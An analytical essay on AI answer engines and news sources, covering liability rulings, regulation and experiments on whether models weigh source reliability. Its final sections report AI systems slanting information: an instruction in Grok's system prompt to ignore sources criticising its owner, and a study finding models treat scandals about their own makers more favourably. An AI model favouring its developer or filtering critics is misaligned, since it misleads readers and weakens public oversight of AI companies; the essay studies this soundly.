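Suppose, as in the earlier model, that an answer engine always names the right outlet but turns 2.7% of true claims false, the rate assumed for AI Overviews. Among 1,000 claims from a careful outlet, 50 were already false when published, and the engine adds about 26 errors. Among 1,000 from a careless outlet, 300 were already false, and the engine adds about 19. The engine therefore accounts for a third of the errors under the careful outlet's name, compared with 6% for the careless one. If the careful outlet cut its own error rate to 1%, the engine would account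 for nearly three-quarters of the errors under that outlet's name.

When an AI answer names an outlet in its text, readers can credit or blame the outlet for what it published, but they may also blame it for the engine's errors. That may be why broadcasters ask for accurate paraphrasing as well as prominent links.

An outlet has few ways to protect itself. It can block AI companies' crawlers, but *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that publishers that did so lost traffic overall, and plausibly suggests that this is because fewer answers then mention them, so fewer people think of visiting them. Even if an outlet blocks crawlers, the engine can still cite a copy, as ChatGPT did with the USA Today story on Yahoo News. A large broadcaster can complain in public, as the BBC did when Apple's news notifications put a false headline under its name, but a local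 paper may never learn that an answer has misquoted it.

People in the workshops expected corrections to appear wherever they might see the summary again, but the outlet cannot correct the answer. Only the company that runs the engine can do that, and it would have to contact earlier users to tell them that the Courier had been right.

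## Legal cases and rules on who answers for a merged answer

Courts assign blame for false statements too, but first they have to decide whose statement it was. Merged answers make that hard to settle.

### Publishers and search engines

A newspaper is legally responsible for what it prints, often including false accusations it repeats from others. A search engine that lists links is usually liable for what the linked pages say only if it learns of a violation and fails to remove or block the content, according to *KI Flash* (2026), a briefing from the German law firm SKW Schwarz.

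LG München I (2026), a judgment of the Munich Regional Court, summarises two earlier decisions by Germany's highest civil court. In 2018 that court reasoned that people need search engines to find anything online, and that a duty to check every page in advance would threaten the search engines' existence. A search engine therefore has to act only when someone reports a violation that is obvious at first glance. In 2013 the court was stricter about autocomplete, the feature that suggests search terms. Because Google's own program produces the suggestions, Google is responsible for them in principle, though normally only once it knows of the problem.

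In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided, but it does not protect what a company writes itself. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that text composed by AI would fall outside the protection, but his remark was not a ruling.

A merged answer fits neither category well. Its information comes from other people's pages, as in a list of links, but the company's own system generates the wording.

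### False headlines under the BBC's name

The first prominent dispute of this kind never reached a court. In December 2024, Apple launched an AI feature in Britain that summarised iPhone notifications. Within days, according to a BBC report at the time, one summary made it appear that BBC News had published a story saying Luigi Mangione had shot himself. Mangione, who was accused of killing the head of the American insurer UnitedHealthcare, had not shot himself.

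Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) describes two more false alerts that carried the BBC's logo. One said that Luke Littler had won the world darts final before it was played, and the other said that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. Apple's feature also garbled headlines from Sky News, The New York Times and The Washington Post.

According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, the broadcaster complained to Apple in December and got no response until January. Apple first promised an update to make it clearer that AI had written the summaries. Critics thought this was too little, and Apple then switched the feature off for news and entertainment apps.

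Apple brought the summaries back in a test version of its software in July 2025. AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* quotes the new warning, shown in red text, that a summary might change a headline's meaning and that users should verify the information. The warning may make people more cautious, but it doesn't help them work out whether Apple or the BBC made a particular mistake. That was especially hard to guess with the original alerts, because they seemed to come from the news organisations' own apps.

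### Newspapers against Perplexity

Other outlets have sued over false text attributed to them. Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, and the New York Post sued Perplexity in federal court in New York in October 2024. Their complaint is mainly about copyright, but part of it relies on trademark law. One example in the complaint is an answer that reproduced two paragraphs of a Post story about a dispute between Congressman Jim Jordan and the European Union, then added five paragraphs that were not in the story.

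In August 2025, the judge refused to dismiss the case or move it to another court. The New York Times sued Perplexity in New York that December and likewise alleged that the company had shown invented text beside the newspaper's trademarks.

Trademarks exist so that buyers can tell who made a product. If a bakery sells stale bread under a rival's name, customers will avoid the rival, and the newspapers say that invented paragraphs published under their names harm them in the same way. Trademark claims protect an outlet's reputation more directly than copyright claims do. But they depend on the outlet's name appearing, so they can't help a newspaper when an answer uses its reporting without credit.

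### Defamation suits in the United States

People and companies have also sued over statements about them in AI answers. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft in 2023 because its search engine Bing had merged facts about him with facts about Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to wage war against the United States. The merged answer would have been false even if every source was accurate about the man it described. The case went to private arbitration in 2024 without a public ruling on whose statement the answer was.

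Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 after an AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River over deceptive sales practices. Wolf River said customers had cancelled contracts as a result, so it could cite a financial loss, which few victims of a wrong answer can do.

Mark Walters, a radio host, lost a case against OpenAI in Georgia in May 2025. ChatGPT had told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The journalist found that this was false and never published it. The judge ruled that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, partly because ChatGPT warned users about errors. The judge also found that Walters had not shown negligence or any loss. The ruling does not settle what happens when an answer reaches someone who believes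 it.

### The Munich ruling

The Munich court gave much less weight to the idea that users know AI makes mistakes. The case concerned a publishing house and its subsidiary, which sells books and magazines on technology and history. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the name of the publisher's online shop. Anyone who accepted the suggestion saw an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and confirmed the accusation. It described subscription traps and frequent changes of name, and advised readers on how to protect themselves.

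The overview confused the publisher with other companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

The publisher complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so the publisher filled in an online form. On 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews told readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. Anyone who had believed the January version would have had to search again to see this correction.

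On 28 May the court granted most of the injunction the publisher wanted, and news agencies reported the decision on 12 June. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) says the falsehood was ordinary but the theory of liability was not. The court held that the overview was Google's own statement because Google's system had evaluated the material in its own words, under its own headings, and above all had made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court added that victims would otherwise have a gap in their protection, because they could not sue the websites for claims the websites had never made.

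Google argued that readers could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, where a publisher can be liable for a false headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The court also observed that the overview would lose much of its usefulness if people had to check every link. In Pew's browsing records, people rarely clicked the links in summaries, which suggests that the court was right about how people read.

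The court also declined to extend the 2018 and 2013 decisions to overviews, because people can use a search engine without them and Google can compare an overview with its source pages without contacting anyone. The court left open whether the duty to check begins only after a complaint, since Google had received one and had not checked.

Google also submitted bad customer reviews of the publisher as evidence. The court said that complaints from unknown reviewers did not prove the accusations, and that Google had not shown that it or its AI had examined them. An engine's operator may therefore be liable if the engine presents an unreliable complaint as fact, even when it has a source.

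The court treated one accusation as opinion but gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual, because an algorithm had generated the text, which did not express anyone's conviction. Google therefore had to answer for the statement. This is one way to close the responsibility gap that Löhr described without treating the AI system itself as responsible.

The order forbids Google from repeating the false claims and sets a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It awards no damages, and German law allows such an order without proof of fault. The court rejected two of the publisher's requests. One concerned a claim that the publisher worked with a particular debt collector. The claim was not damaging enough for Google to have to prove it, and the publisher had not shown that it was false.

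The injunction is preliminary. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported that Google would appeal, but no appeal decision seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

### A different view from Berlin

Four days after the Munich judgment, another German court described the same product very differently. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to AI Overviews and AI Mode answers that listed cheap imitations of its brands and linked to the sellers. The court held that this was not trademark use by Google. It reasoned that an attentive user sees an overview as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create its own content, and that this would be true even if the text did not expressly refer to its sources.

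The Berlin court also stated that Google has no influence on which sources an answer uses. That is hard to reconcile with Google's own account that its ranking systems retrieve the pages before its model writes the text. It is easier to accept the court's narrower point that the perfume company had shown no sign of Google favouring its advertisers.

SKW Schwarz argues that the rulings do not necessarily conflict. The perfume answers largely repeated the ordinary results, while the Munich overview added new accusations. Trademark liability also depends separately on whether a company used a brand to promote its own business. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by another law firm, Grünecker, argues that the contrast is sharper and that the Berlin approach is closer to the traditional European distinction between creating content and passing it on.

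Both courts relied on an imagined reasonable user, and neither cited evidence of what real users think. In the BBC and Ipsos survey, more people blamed the AI or its provider than the news outlet, which is closer to the Munich court's view.

### British and European rules

Regulators can impose duties on answer engines before anyone has suffered a loss. On 3 June 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed rules on how Google uses publishers' content in generative AI (*Google search publisher conduct requirement*, 2026). It could do so because it had designated Google as having strategic market status, a category for companies with lasting power over a digital market. The CMA's *Publisher CR final decision* defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so the rules cover a local blog as well as the BBC.

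The British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction* and the CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026) summarise the main duties. The table's last column shows what each duty might do for readers.

| Subject | What Google must do | Possible effect on source tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews and out of the training of Google's models | Outlets that opt out disappear from answers, though copies of their stories may remain |
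| Ranking | Not push publishers who opt out down the ordinary results | Readers can still find those outlets through links |
| Attribution | Credit publishers clearly and give a link that is easy to spot | Readers notice more often who made a claim |
| Data | Tell publishers how people engage with their content in AI features | Outlets learn how much attention they get, but not necessarily what the answers said |

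Google had until 3 December 2026 to comply, and has three more months to give publishers control over individual pages. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today* reports that the company expected to launch parts of the control in June. The main deadline has only just passed, so there is little evidence yet of how the rules affect readers. The CMA has said it may take further action.

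The attribution duty addresses the first step of source tracking, identifying the source, but when an answer misreports a newspaper's article, a more prominent credit does the newspaper more harm. An outlet can avoid this by opting out, but then people who read only the answers won't see it. Outlets with loyal subscribers lose the least by opting out, so answers may come to depend more on outlets that need the exposure.

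In December 2025, the European Commission opened a competition investigation into whether Google uses publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate payment, and whether publishers can refuse this use without losing their place in search. Opening the investigation imposed no duties on Google, and the Commission has no legal deadline for finishing it. Because the case concerns payment and publishers' choice, a decision against Google might not change how AI answers credit their sources.

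LG München I noted that the EU's AI Act gives someone in the Munich publisher's position only the right to complain to a supervisory authority, in addition to any rights under other laws. The court also held that Google could not use the exemptions in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because those protect companies that handle other people's content.

### What liability does and does not reach

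Suppose the answer engine in the tap-water example had attached another town's failed lead test to the neighbour's town. The local water company might sue if it could show that the answer had damaged its business, but the neighbour would not sue over the price of some bottled water. If the answer wrongly named the Courier as its source, the newspaper might have a claim, but it would have to learn of the error and have a saved copy of the answer, because the next search may produce different text. The Munich publisher could prove its case partly because someone had emailed copies of the overviews.

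The neighbour would not learn from a ruling against the engine whether the Courier is careful. Reading the court's record would help little, because the published Munich judgment omits the names of most of the companies involved.

Liability could still affect outlets indirectly. If the Courier had falsely accused a business and an overview repeated the accusation as fact, the business might sue Google as well as the newspaper. Google would then have a reason to use the Courier less, as Tirole's firm has a reason to fire a careless worker. Readers would not see this happen, and whether an outlet was punished would depend on whether its victims could afford lawyers.

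Under defamation law, a company may also have to pay damages if its answer engine falsely calls an outlet dishonest, but probably nobody can sue if the engine falsely calls a careless outlet reliable. In Munich, Google had the burden of showing that the most damaging factual claims were true. A company facing that burden might hesitate to tell readers that a supposed local newspaper belongs to a political group, even when it does. NewsGuard found that chatbots already leave out this kind of background.

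### Whether liability would make engines say less

Grünecker warns that if courts treat every generated answer as the provider's own statement, providers will moderate too strictly. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a search company earns 1p from each answer about a named business, and one such answer in a million leads to a £50,000 claim. The expected cost is 5p per answer, so the company would do better to refuse all questions about businesses. But if a check costing 0.2p per answer prevented 90% of the claims, the expected cost would fall to 0.7p, making answers profitable again.

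The objection therefore depends on how well and how cheaply a company can check its answers. Google told the Munich court that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence. Xu and colleagues used an automated check to compare thousands of AI Overviews with the pages they cited, which shows that large-scale checking is possible. Such checks might have caught the accusations against the Munich publisher, which the linked pages did not support.

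They would not catch a false claim that the source itself had published. The easiest way for a company to protect itself against such claims is to drop any source that might cause trouble. A cautious company would prefer large news agencies to small investigative sites, whose accusations are risky to repeat even when they are true. Making liability begin only after a complaint would ease this pressure, but it would also give anyone who dislikes an accurate report a reason to complain, and the company would find it easier to delete the disputed sentence than to investigate it.

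Refusing to answer might harm source tracking less than dropping sources does. When Google withholds an overview, people still get a list of results with the outlets' names. But a standalone chatbot that refuses to answer may leave its user with nothing.

A provider can also lower its legal risk by naming who made a claim. SKW Schwarz concludes that a provider is more likely to be liable the further an answer moves beyond its sources. Google therefore asserts less if it writes "The Courier reported on Monday that the water had failed a lead test" than if it writes "The water failed a lead test". Attribution would not be a complete defence, since the Munich order also forbids Google from spreading the false claims as someone else's. But it lets readers know which newspaper to hold responsible if the report proves false.

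## Whether AI systems can keep track of reliability for their readers

Naming the newspaper behind a claim helps only readers who keep track of which newspapers are reliable. Defenders of answer engines argue that the engines can do this for them. An answer engine can compare the Courier's story with every other report on the town's water, store the result, and, if the story appears wrong, give the Courier less weight the next time the paper writes about lead. A search company could do this for thousands of outlets in many languages, while an attentive reader might manage a dozen.

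Answer engines would then track which sources are reliable for readers, who would need to judge a few answer engines instead of thousands of outlets. Careless outlets would still lose part of their audience.

To keep track of reliability for its readers, an AI system needs accurate information about outlets' records and has to apply it when writing an answer. Outsiders also need a way to check the records and how the system uses them.

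### Chatbots against search engines

The best evidence for letting AI systems track reliability for readers comes from a test that NPR and NewsGuard ran in July 2026. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed it was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

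According to NPR, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda*, reports that the chatbots did not challenge the story at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%), and that every relevant link repeated the falsehood on 18 of 120 search results pages (15%).

This comparison favored the search engines, since a page passed if it had one sound link, even one few people would click. But one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, and the test included no Russian chatbot, which may explain part of the gap. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary links did. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Bing's did not. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many failed answers still contained useful context and links.

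Some chatbots judged the sources as well as the claim. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT answered that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media, not audited data. Chatbots may also find sources that few readers could find themselves. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that they had found a rebuttal, available only in Turkish, of a conspiracy theory.

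In a response to the researchers, Meta AI wrongly attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally to the French magazine Le Point. The story came from a video that imitated the magazine, and pro-Russian websites had spread it. A system that keeps records of outlets' reliability would wrongly lower Le Point's score if it made the same mistake.

Chatbots' success also depends partly on people having already checked the claims. Abu-Fadel describes separate research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, in which AI models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that none had. If answer engines reduce the income of the outlets that do this checking, the engines may become less able to debunk new false stories.

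Other tests give less favourable results. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Part of the rise came from chatbots no longer declining to answer, as they had 31% of the time in 2024. Among the questions they answered, the rate rose from about 26% to 35%. By May 2026 NewsGuard put the rate at about 29%.

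The results also depend on which pages a chatbot can find. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 AI tools on ten pro-China falsehoods. The tools repeated the falsehoods 24% of the time in English and 33% of the time in Mandarin. NewsGuard attributes the gap to differences in the sources and systems the tools use in each language. A system that had good records of which outlets are reliable, and used them well, should have been less affected by the language of the question.

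In the Forum AI study of four chatbots, 35% of answers about foreign policy cited state-controlled media such as Russia's RT, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show that the chatbots treated RT's reporting as reliable, since an answer can cite a state outlet to rebut it. NPR found that chatbots and search engines pointed to state media at similar rates.

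### Knowing which source is better and acting on it

AI models do fairly well when researchers ask them to rate outlets for reliability. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), three models consistently identified the websites that NewsGuard rates as unreliable, but they also tended to misclassify right-leaning outlets as unreliable. Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues improved such ratings in *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) by asking models about the criteria that professional fact-checkers use.

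Models often fail to apply these ratings when they answer a question. For *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) had an AI model write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, so that the models being tested could not rely on what they had learned in training. The documents imitated sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction. Ahdritz and Kleiman gave each document a web address or marked its source as unknown, and told the models to disregard untrustworthy sources.

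The model had three tasks. In the first, only an untrustworthy document contained the answer, so the correct response was "I don't know." In the second, a good source and a poor one gave different figures. In the third, the model had to write a summary without using facts from the poor source. The table gives error rates, averaged here across the types of source.

| Task | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
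|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore an untrustworthy document | 99.5% | 99.7% | 52% |
| Choose between contradictory sources | 20% | 5% | 9% |
| Keep poor sources out of a summary | 41% | 54% | 23% |

The models were much better at choosing between two sources than at rejecting the only one they had. That is a serious weakness for an answer engine, because an obscure subject may have only one page about it. The summary task is closest to what answer engines do, but its scoring counted any fact taken from Reddit as an error, even though Ahdritz and Kleiman class Reddit as potentially trustworthy. Excluding Reddit, Gemini's error rate falls to about 10%, while o3's is still 48%.

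All the models could identify the better sources when asked. In a version of the test using real news articles, Gemini wrote that a Reuters report was more trustworthy than a conflicting one from an unknown source, but then answered "I don't know". Models that reason step by step before answering generally did better, which suggests that newer systems may have improved, but there seem to be no results yet for models released in 2026.

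A larger experiment, which included the later models GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, found a similar weakness. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as the ratio of pupils to teachers in Angola in 1984. They then told each model that a particular news site had given a different figure, and recorded how far it changed its answer. They used 132 real news sites and ran about 670,000 trials.

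If models took account of reliability, they would change their answers more for a reliable site than for an unreliable one. They did so in 51% or 52% of comparisons, barely better than chance. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both effects were small. Newer and larger models were better at telling whether a figure was plausible but no better at taking account of its source.

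The experiment was a hard test of source tracking, because the researchers assigned figures to sites at random. The BBC was as likely to supply a wrong figure as a fringe website, so ignoring both was right if a model could answer correctly without them. GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers when the researchers gave it a wrong figure. But people use answer engines largely for questions a model can't answer without sources, such as what this week's water test found.

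Asking the models to rate each site before reconsidering their answers made them only slightly more sensitive to reliability. Their ratings agreed moderately well with experts' ratings (a correlation of 0.41). In *ConflictScore* (2026), a similar instruction raised one model's score on a truthfulness test only from 85.03 to 85.19.

Engineers can also build reliability into the search itself. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each page's relevance score by a reliability score for its type of source, so an official report can outrank an anonymous post. The system would need a score for each outlet to distinguish the Courier from a careless newspaper, since both are the same type of source.

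### Names, repetition and uneven standards

A source's name has much more influence when a model has to choose between articles. For *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models three reports on each of 3,855 news events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which reports the models selected. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect, and sometimes made the imbalance worse.

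This result and the finding that names barely matter come from different tasks, so they don't necessarily conflict. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured how much a claim changed an answer the model had already given, whereas Khan and colleagues made the models pick one report as the best. An answer engine selects pages before it writes, so an outlet's name could affect whether the engine uses a report but have little effect on how much the answer relies on that report. A careful reader would do almost the opposite, looking at many reports and giving more weight to the reliable ones.

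AI models can give more weight to how often a claim appears than to its source. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 models on pairs of conflicting facts attributed to invented sources. Most models favoured government agencies, followed by newspapers, and gave least weight to individuals and social media accounts. But every model switched to the social media version when it appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same account. When it appeared once and two accounts were named as supporting it, the models stayed with the government's version.

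The models were therefore responding to repeated text rather than to a second independent source. Under Goldman's formula a copy adds no evidence, yet the two websites that copied the Courier's story could lead a model to reject an accurate notice from the town council. Schuster and colleagues trained one small model further and reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%, while largely preserving the model's preference for official sources. The experiment used only models that anyone can download, and they had to choose between fixed answers. A commercial answer engine may already filter out duplicate pages.

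Even recent commercial models do not apply one consistent rule to sources. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) describes a study in which AI systems rated the strength of the same short political arguments attributed to different sources. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average of 0.36 out of 1 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an American anti-war group, and 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans. The model scored a civil-rights argument almost the same for both groups, at 0.74 and 0.72. A simple preference for one group would have produced a similar gap on both arguments.

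One possible explanation is that the system gives lower scores to arguments that don't fit the group. But in an earlier, less controlled set of conversations, a poor fit sometimes raised the score. Claude Sonnet 4 lowered its score for an argument in favour of Germany's limit on public borrowing when it was attributed to a Social Democrat, because the position seemed out of character. It raised its score for an argument against the limit when it was attributed to Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative, because such a change of mind suggested the reasons must be strong. The model wrote in one conversation that an argument should stand on its own merits, and in another that it was important to consider the source.

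Loi thinks AI systems should sometimes consider who is speaking, since that is real evidence when nobody can check a claim directly. He argues that companies should write down when a source should count and apply the same rules to all political sides. The study concerns arguments, which readers can assess for themselves, so it may overstate how uneven the systems are on factual questions, such as those about tap water.

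### Tools that show readers the record

Some developers would rather give readers the records and let them judge. On 12 May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its browser extension would show a score out of 100 beside each source cited in ChatGPT and Gemini answers. Russia's state news agency TASS, for example, gets 15. Journalists write the ratings, and the extension covers more than 13,000 sites. OpenAI and Google did not build this feature, so only people who pay for the extension see it.

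NewsGuard has published no test of whether these scores change what chatbot users believe. Aslett and colleagues found no measurable average effect in their experiment on NewsGuard's earlier labels. The scores might matter more in a chatbot, where readers see less of the outlets, but people who buy such an extension are probably already careful about sources.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, proposes a more ambitious reliability tracker in *Design Sketches* (2025). The tracker would collect an outlet's or a person's past statements and sample specific claims from them. An AI system would then compare factual claims with primary sources, predictions with what happened, and promises with what the person did. Readers could see separate scores for each subject and inspect the judgements behind them.

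Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars. At $100 each, assessing 35,000 sources (about as many as NewsGuard covers for its business customers) would cost $3.5 million. That is a small sum for a large search company, though it would have to repeat the assessments as outlets changed. The proposal also addresses some practical difficulties, such as vague claims, which the tracker would score by averaging over their plausible meanings.

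Forethought also proposes provenance tracing, which would follow a claim back through citations to the original evidence and detect sources that cite one another in a circle. In the tap-water example, it could show that three of the six links led to a single story. For merged answers, tracing may be more useful than a score, because a reader can't tell from the reliability of three websites whether the sites are independent.

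Forethought says early versions of reliability tracking exist, but it reports no tests on readers. It expects technical problems to be easier to solve than social ones, such as persuading people to use the tools and withstanding attacks from outlets with poor scores. Those outlets might also sue, and under the Munich court's approach the operator might have to prove that a damaging rating was true. Forethought's later essay *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that as AI takes over more research, anyone willing to spend enough on computing will be able to build strong versions of these tools quickly.

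Attention Markets' *Answer Engines Are the Wrong Shape for News* suggests changing the interface instead. Readers would keep articles, documents and transcripts in their own workspace, where an AI model could build timelines and show which sources support or contradict each claim. The sources would stay separate, and every summary would link to the original text. The essay says that most people won't maintain an archive for every story. The workspace is also only a proposal, and would probably suit journalists and researchers better than someone who wants to know whether the water is safe to drink.

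### If every system makes the same mistake

Readers disagree about which newspapers to trust, and that gives some protection against error. Suppose each answer engine has a 10% chance of wrongly rating the Courier as careless. If five engines judge independently, the chance that all of them make this mistake is 1 in 100,000, but it rises to 1 in 10 if they share one ranking. A mistake in that shared ranking would leave the Courier with no other engine through which to reach readers.

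Some evidence suggests that models share a ranking of outlets. Khan and colleagues found that models with strong preferences between outlets ranked them in much the same order, possibly because they had learned from much the same web pages. Ahdritz and Kleiman also found a similar order across models from different companies. This agreement isn't necessarily a fault, since accurate rankings would also agree. But some of these preferences, such as the extra weight models give to popular outlets, clearly have little to do with accuracy.

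Defenders can reply that deployed answer engines do not all use the same sources. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites an audit that found little overlap between the sources in Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini, even though Google runs all three. But two engines can retrieve different pages and still favour the same kinds of outlet, so low overlap doesn't show that their judgements are independent. Concentration also predates answer engines. Yang cites earlier studies in which ordinary search engines drew most of their news from a few popular outlets.

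### New outlets and outlets that write for machines

New outlets have no track record, and they are at a further disadvantage because models favour popular sources. In the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, models favoured newspapers with larger circulations even though all the newspapers were fictional. Fixed lists of approved sources have a similar effect. NewsGuard's own chatbot draws on 12,000 publishers that its analysts have approved, so a new local paper has to wait for their approval.

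AI systems could do better than readers at judging new outlets, though. By the earlier arithmetic, about 20 fact-checked claims are usually enough to tell a careful outlet from a careless one. An AI system could check that many in an outlet's first week, long before most of the public had heard of it. The company running the system would also have to show the outlet's stories to some readers while the outlet's record was short, as in the remedies suggested by Huang's simulation.

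Publishers will also tailor their work to whatever system ranks it. Schuster and colleagues' results suggest that someone could promote a false claim by publishing it several times. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when they gave its name, but only 53% of the time when they gave its account name on X. If a model can't reliably connect a real account with its owner, it may treat a fake account with a convincing name as real.

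A tracker that scores accuracy would create different temptations. An outlet could publish only safe, dull claims, or delete stories that turned out to be wrong. Forethought suggests also recording who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones. Outlets already write headlines for search engines and social media, so the new target should be judged against the old one. Writing for the machine does no harm if accuracy is the easiest way to get a high score, but it will do considerable harm as long as copying a claim takes less effort and works as well.

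### Sources a system cannot reach

Accurately tracking the Courier's reliability doesn't help readers if the answer engine can't retrieve the paper's stories. Klonick and DiResta (2026), in *Invisible Source Skew*, argue that paywalls, blocked crawlers, licences and product decisions shape answers without users knowing. *Attention Markets* adds that licensing deals may favour newsrooms large enough to bargain. Answer engines could then use a larger paper with a contract in place of a small, highly reliable one.

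Government censorship can restrict answers more directly. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer questions on subjects Beijing considers sensitive. A censored chatbot might have perfect records of which outlets were accurate and still be unable to pass on what they reported.

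Reddit has licensed its data to OpenAI, yet its share of the sources cited in ChatGPT's search answers fell from 3.83% in late July and early August 2026 to 0.52% in mid-August, according to figures from the analytics company Promptwatch that Klonick and DiResta report. The decline began on the day that ChatGPT changed how it splits a question into searches. OpenAI may have decided that Reddit was unreliable, and a system that tracks reliability well should sometimes downgrade a source for that reason. The decline may also have been a side effect of the engineering change, and nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right.

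Klonick and DiResta also describe an apparent failure to track a source. Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, seems to have stopped updating its articles on 24 April 2026, leaving more than 13,000 suggested corrections unanswered. By one estimate, AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times. An AI system that tracked reliability well would give a reference work less weight on current events once it stopped making corrections, but readers of an answer can't see whether any engine has done so.

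Klonick and DiResta acknowledge that newspapers and libraries have always made choices about what people can read. Those choices were easier to see because readers at least knew which institution had made them. An answer engine could make its own choices easier to see by publishing its scores for outlets and the errors behind them. Forethought considers this openness probably essential for trust. But publishers would also learn exactly what to imitate, so a company might publish the scores and errors but let only independent auditors see how the ranking uses them.

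## Public oversight of AI when people read about AI through AI

If an answer engine published its reliability scores for newspapers, outsiders could check whether the scores were fair. Such checks matter even more when people ask the engine about the company that built it. Few people can inspect an AI model themselves, so citizens, journalists and legislators judge AI companies by what newspapers, researchers and the companies report. A legislator weighing a company's assurance that its next model is safe needs to know whether the company's earlier assurances proved true, and whether the researchers who disagree have been right before.

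If a legislator reads reports about an AI company through that company's chatbot, the company helps select and word the evidence about itself. Newspaper owners have long been able to slant coverage of their own businesses, but they couldn't reword what rival papers printed about them.

A company could deliberately make its AI system's answers favour the company, or the answers could favour it without anyone intending this. The answers could also be fair to everyone but leave out who said what, so that readers could not hold the company or its critics to their earlier claims.

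### Instructions that favour the owner

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". It was in Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change and said that an employee had made it without asking anyone and that xAI had reversed it once people pointed it out.

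The instruction excluded sources because of what they had said about the owner, regardless of their reliability. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in July 2025 that later instructions applied to the press more broadly, telling Grok to assume some media information was biased, and that users were accusing it of a renewed tilt to the right. Some media information is biased, but a general warning doesn't help anyone tell which outlets are reliable.

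Users caught the February change because xAI lets them read Grok's system prompt. A company can also shape a model's answers through training, which leaves no instruction in the prompt for users to find. Outsiders then have to infer any favouritism from the answers.

### How chatbots describe their makers

The largest test of this kind is in *Corporate Loyalty* by Finke and Casper (2026), who published their plan before running the test. They gave 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies to 21 models, three from each company. Their 25 prompts asked, for example, whether a story was accurate, how it reflected on the company's chief executive, and whether regulators should respond. Other AI models graded the replies from 1 to 5 for tone, substance and completeness.

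Finke and Casper adjusted for differences in how bad each company's scandals were and how gentle each model was in general. They counted a model as partial only if it treated stories about its maker more favourably than expected, given how it treated other stories and how other models treated those about its maker. The table converts their estimates into points on the graders' scale.

| Company | Extra favour its models showed it |
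|---|---|
| xAI | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek | 0.33 |
| Anthropic | 0.19 |
| OpenAI | 0.14 |
| Alibaba | 0.02 |
| Meta | −0.01 |
| Google | −0.04 |

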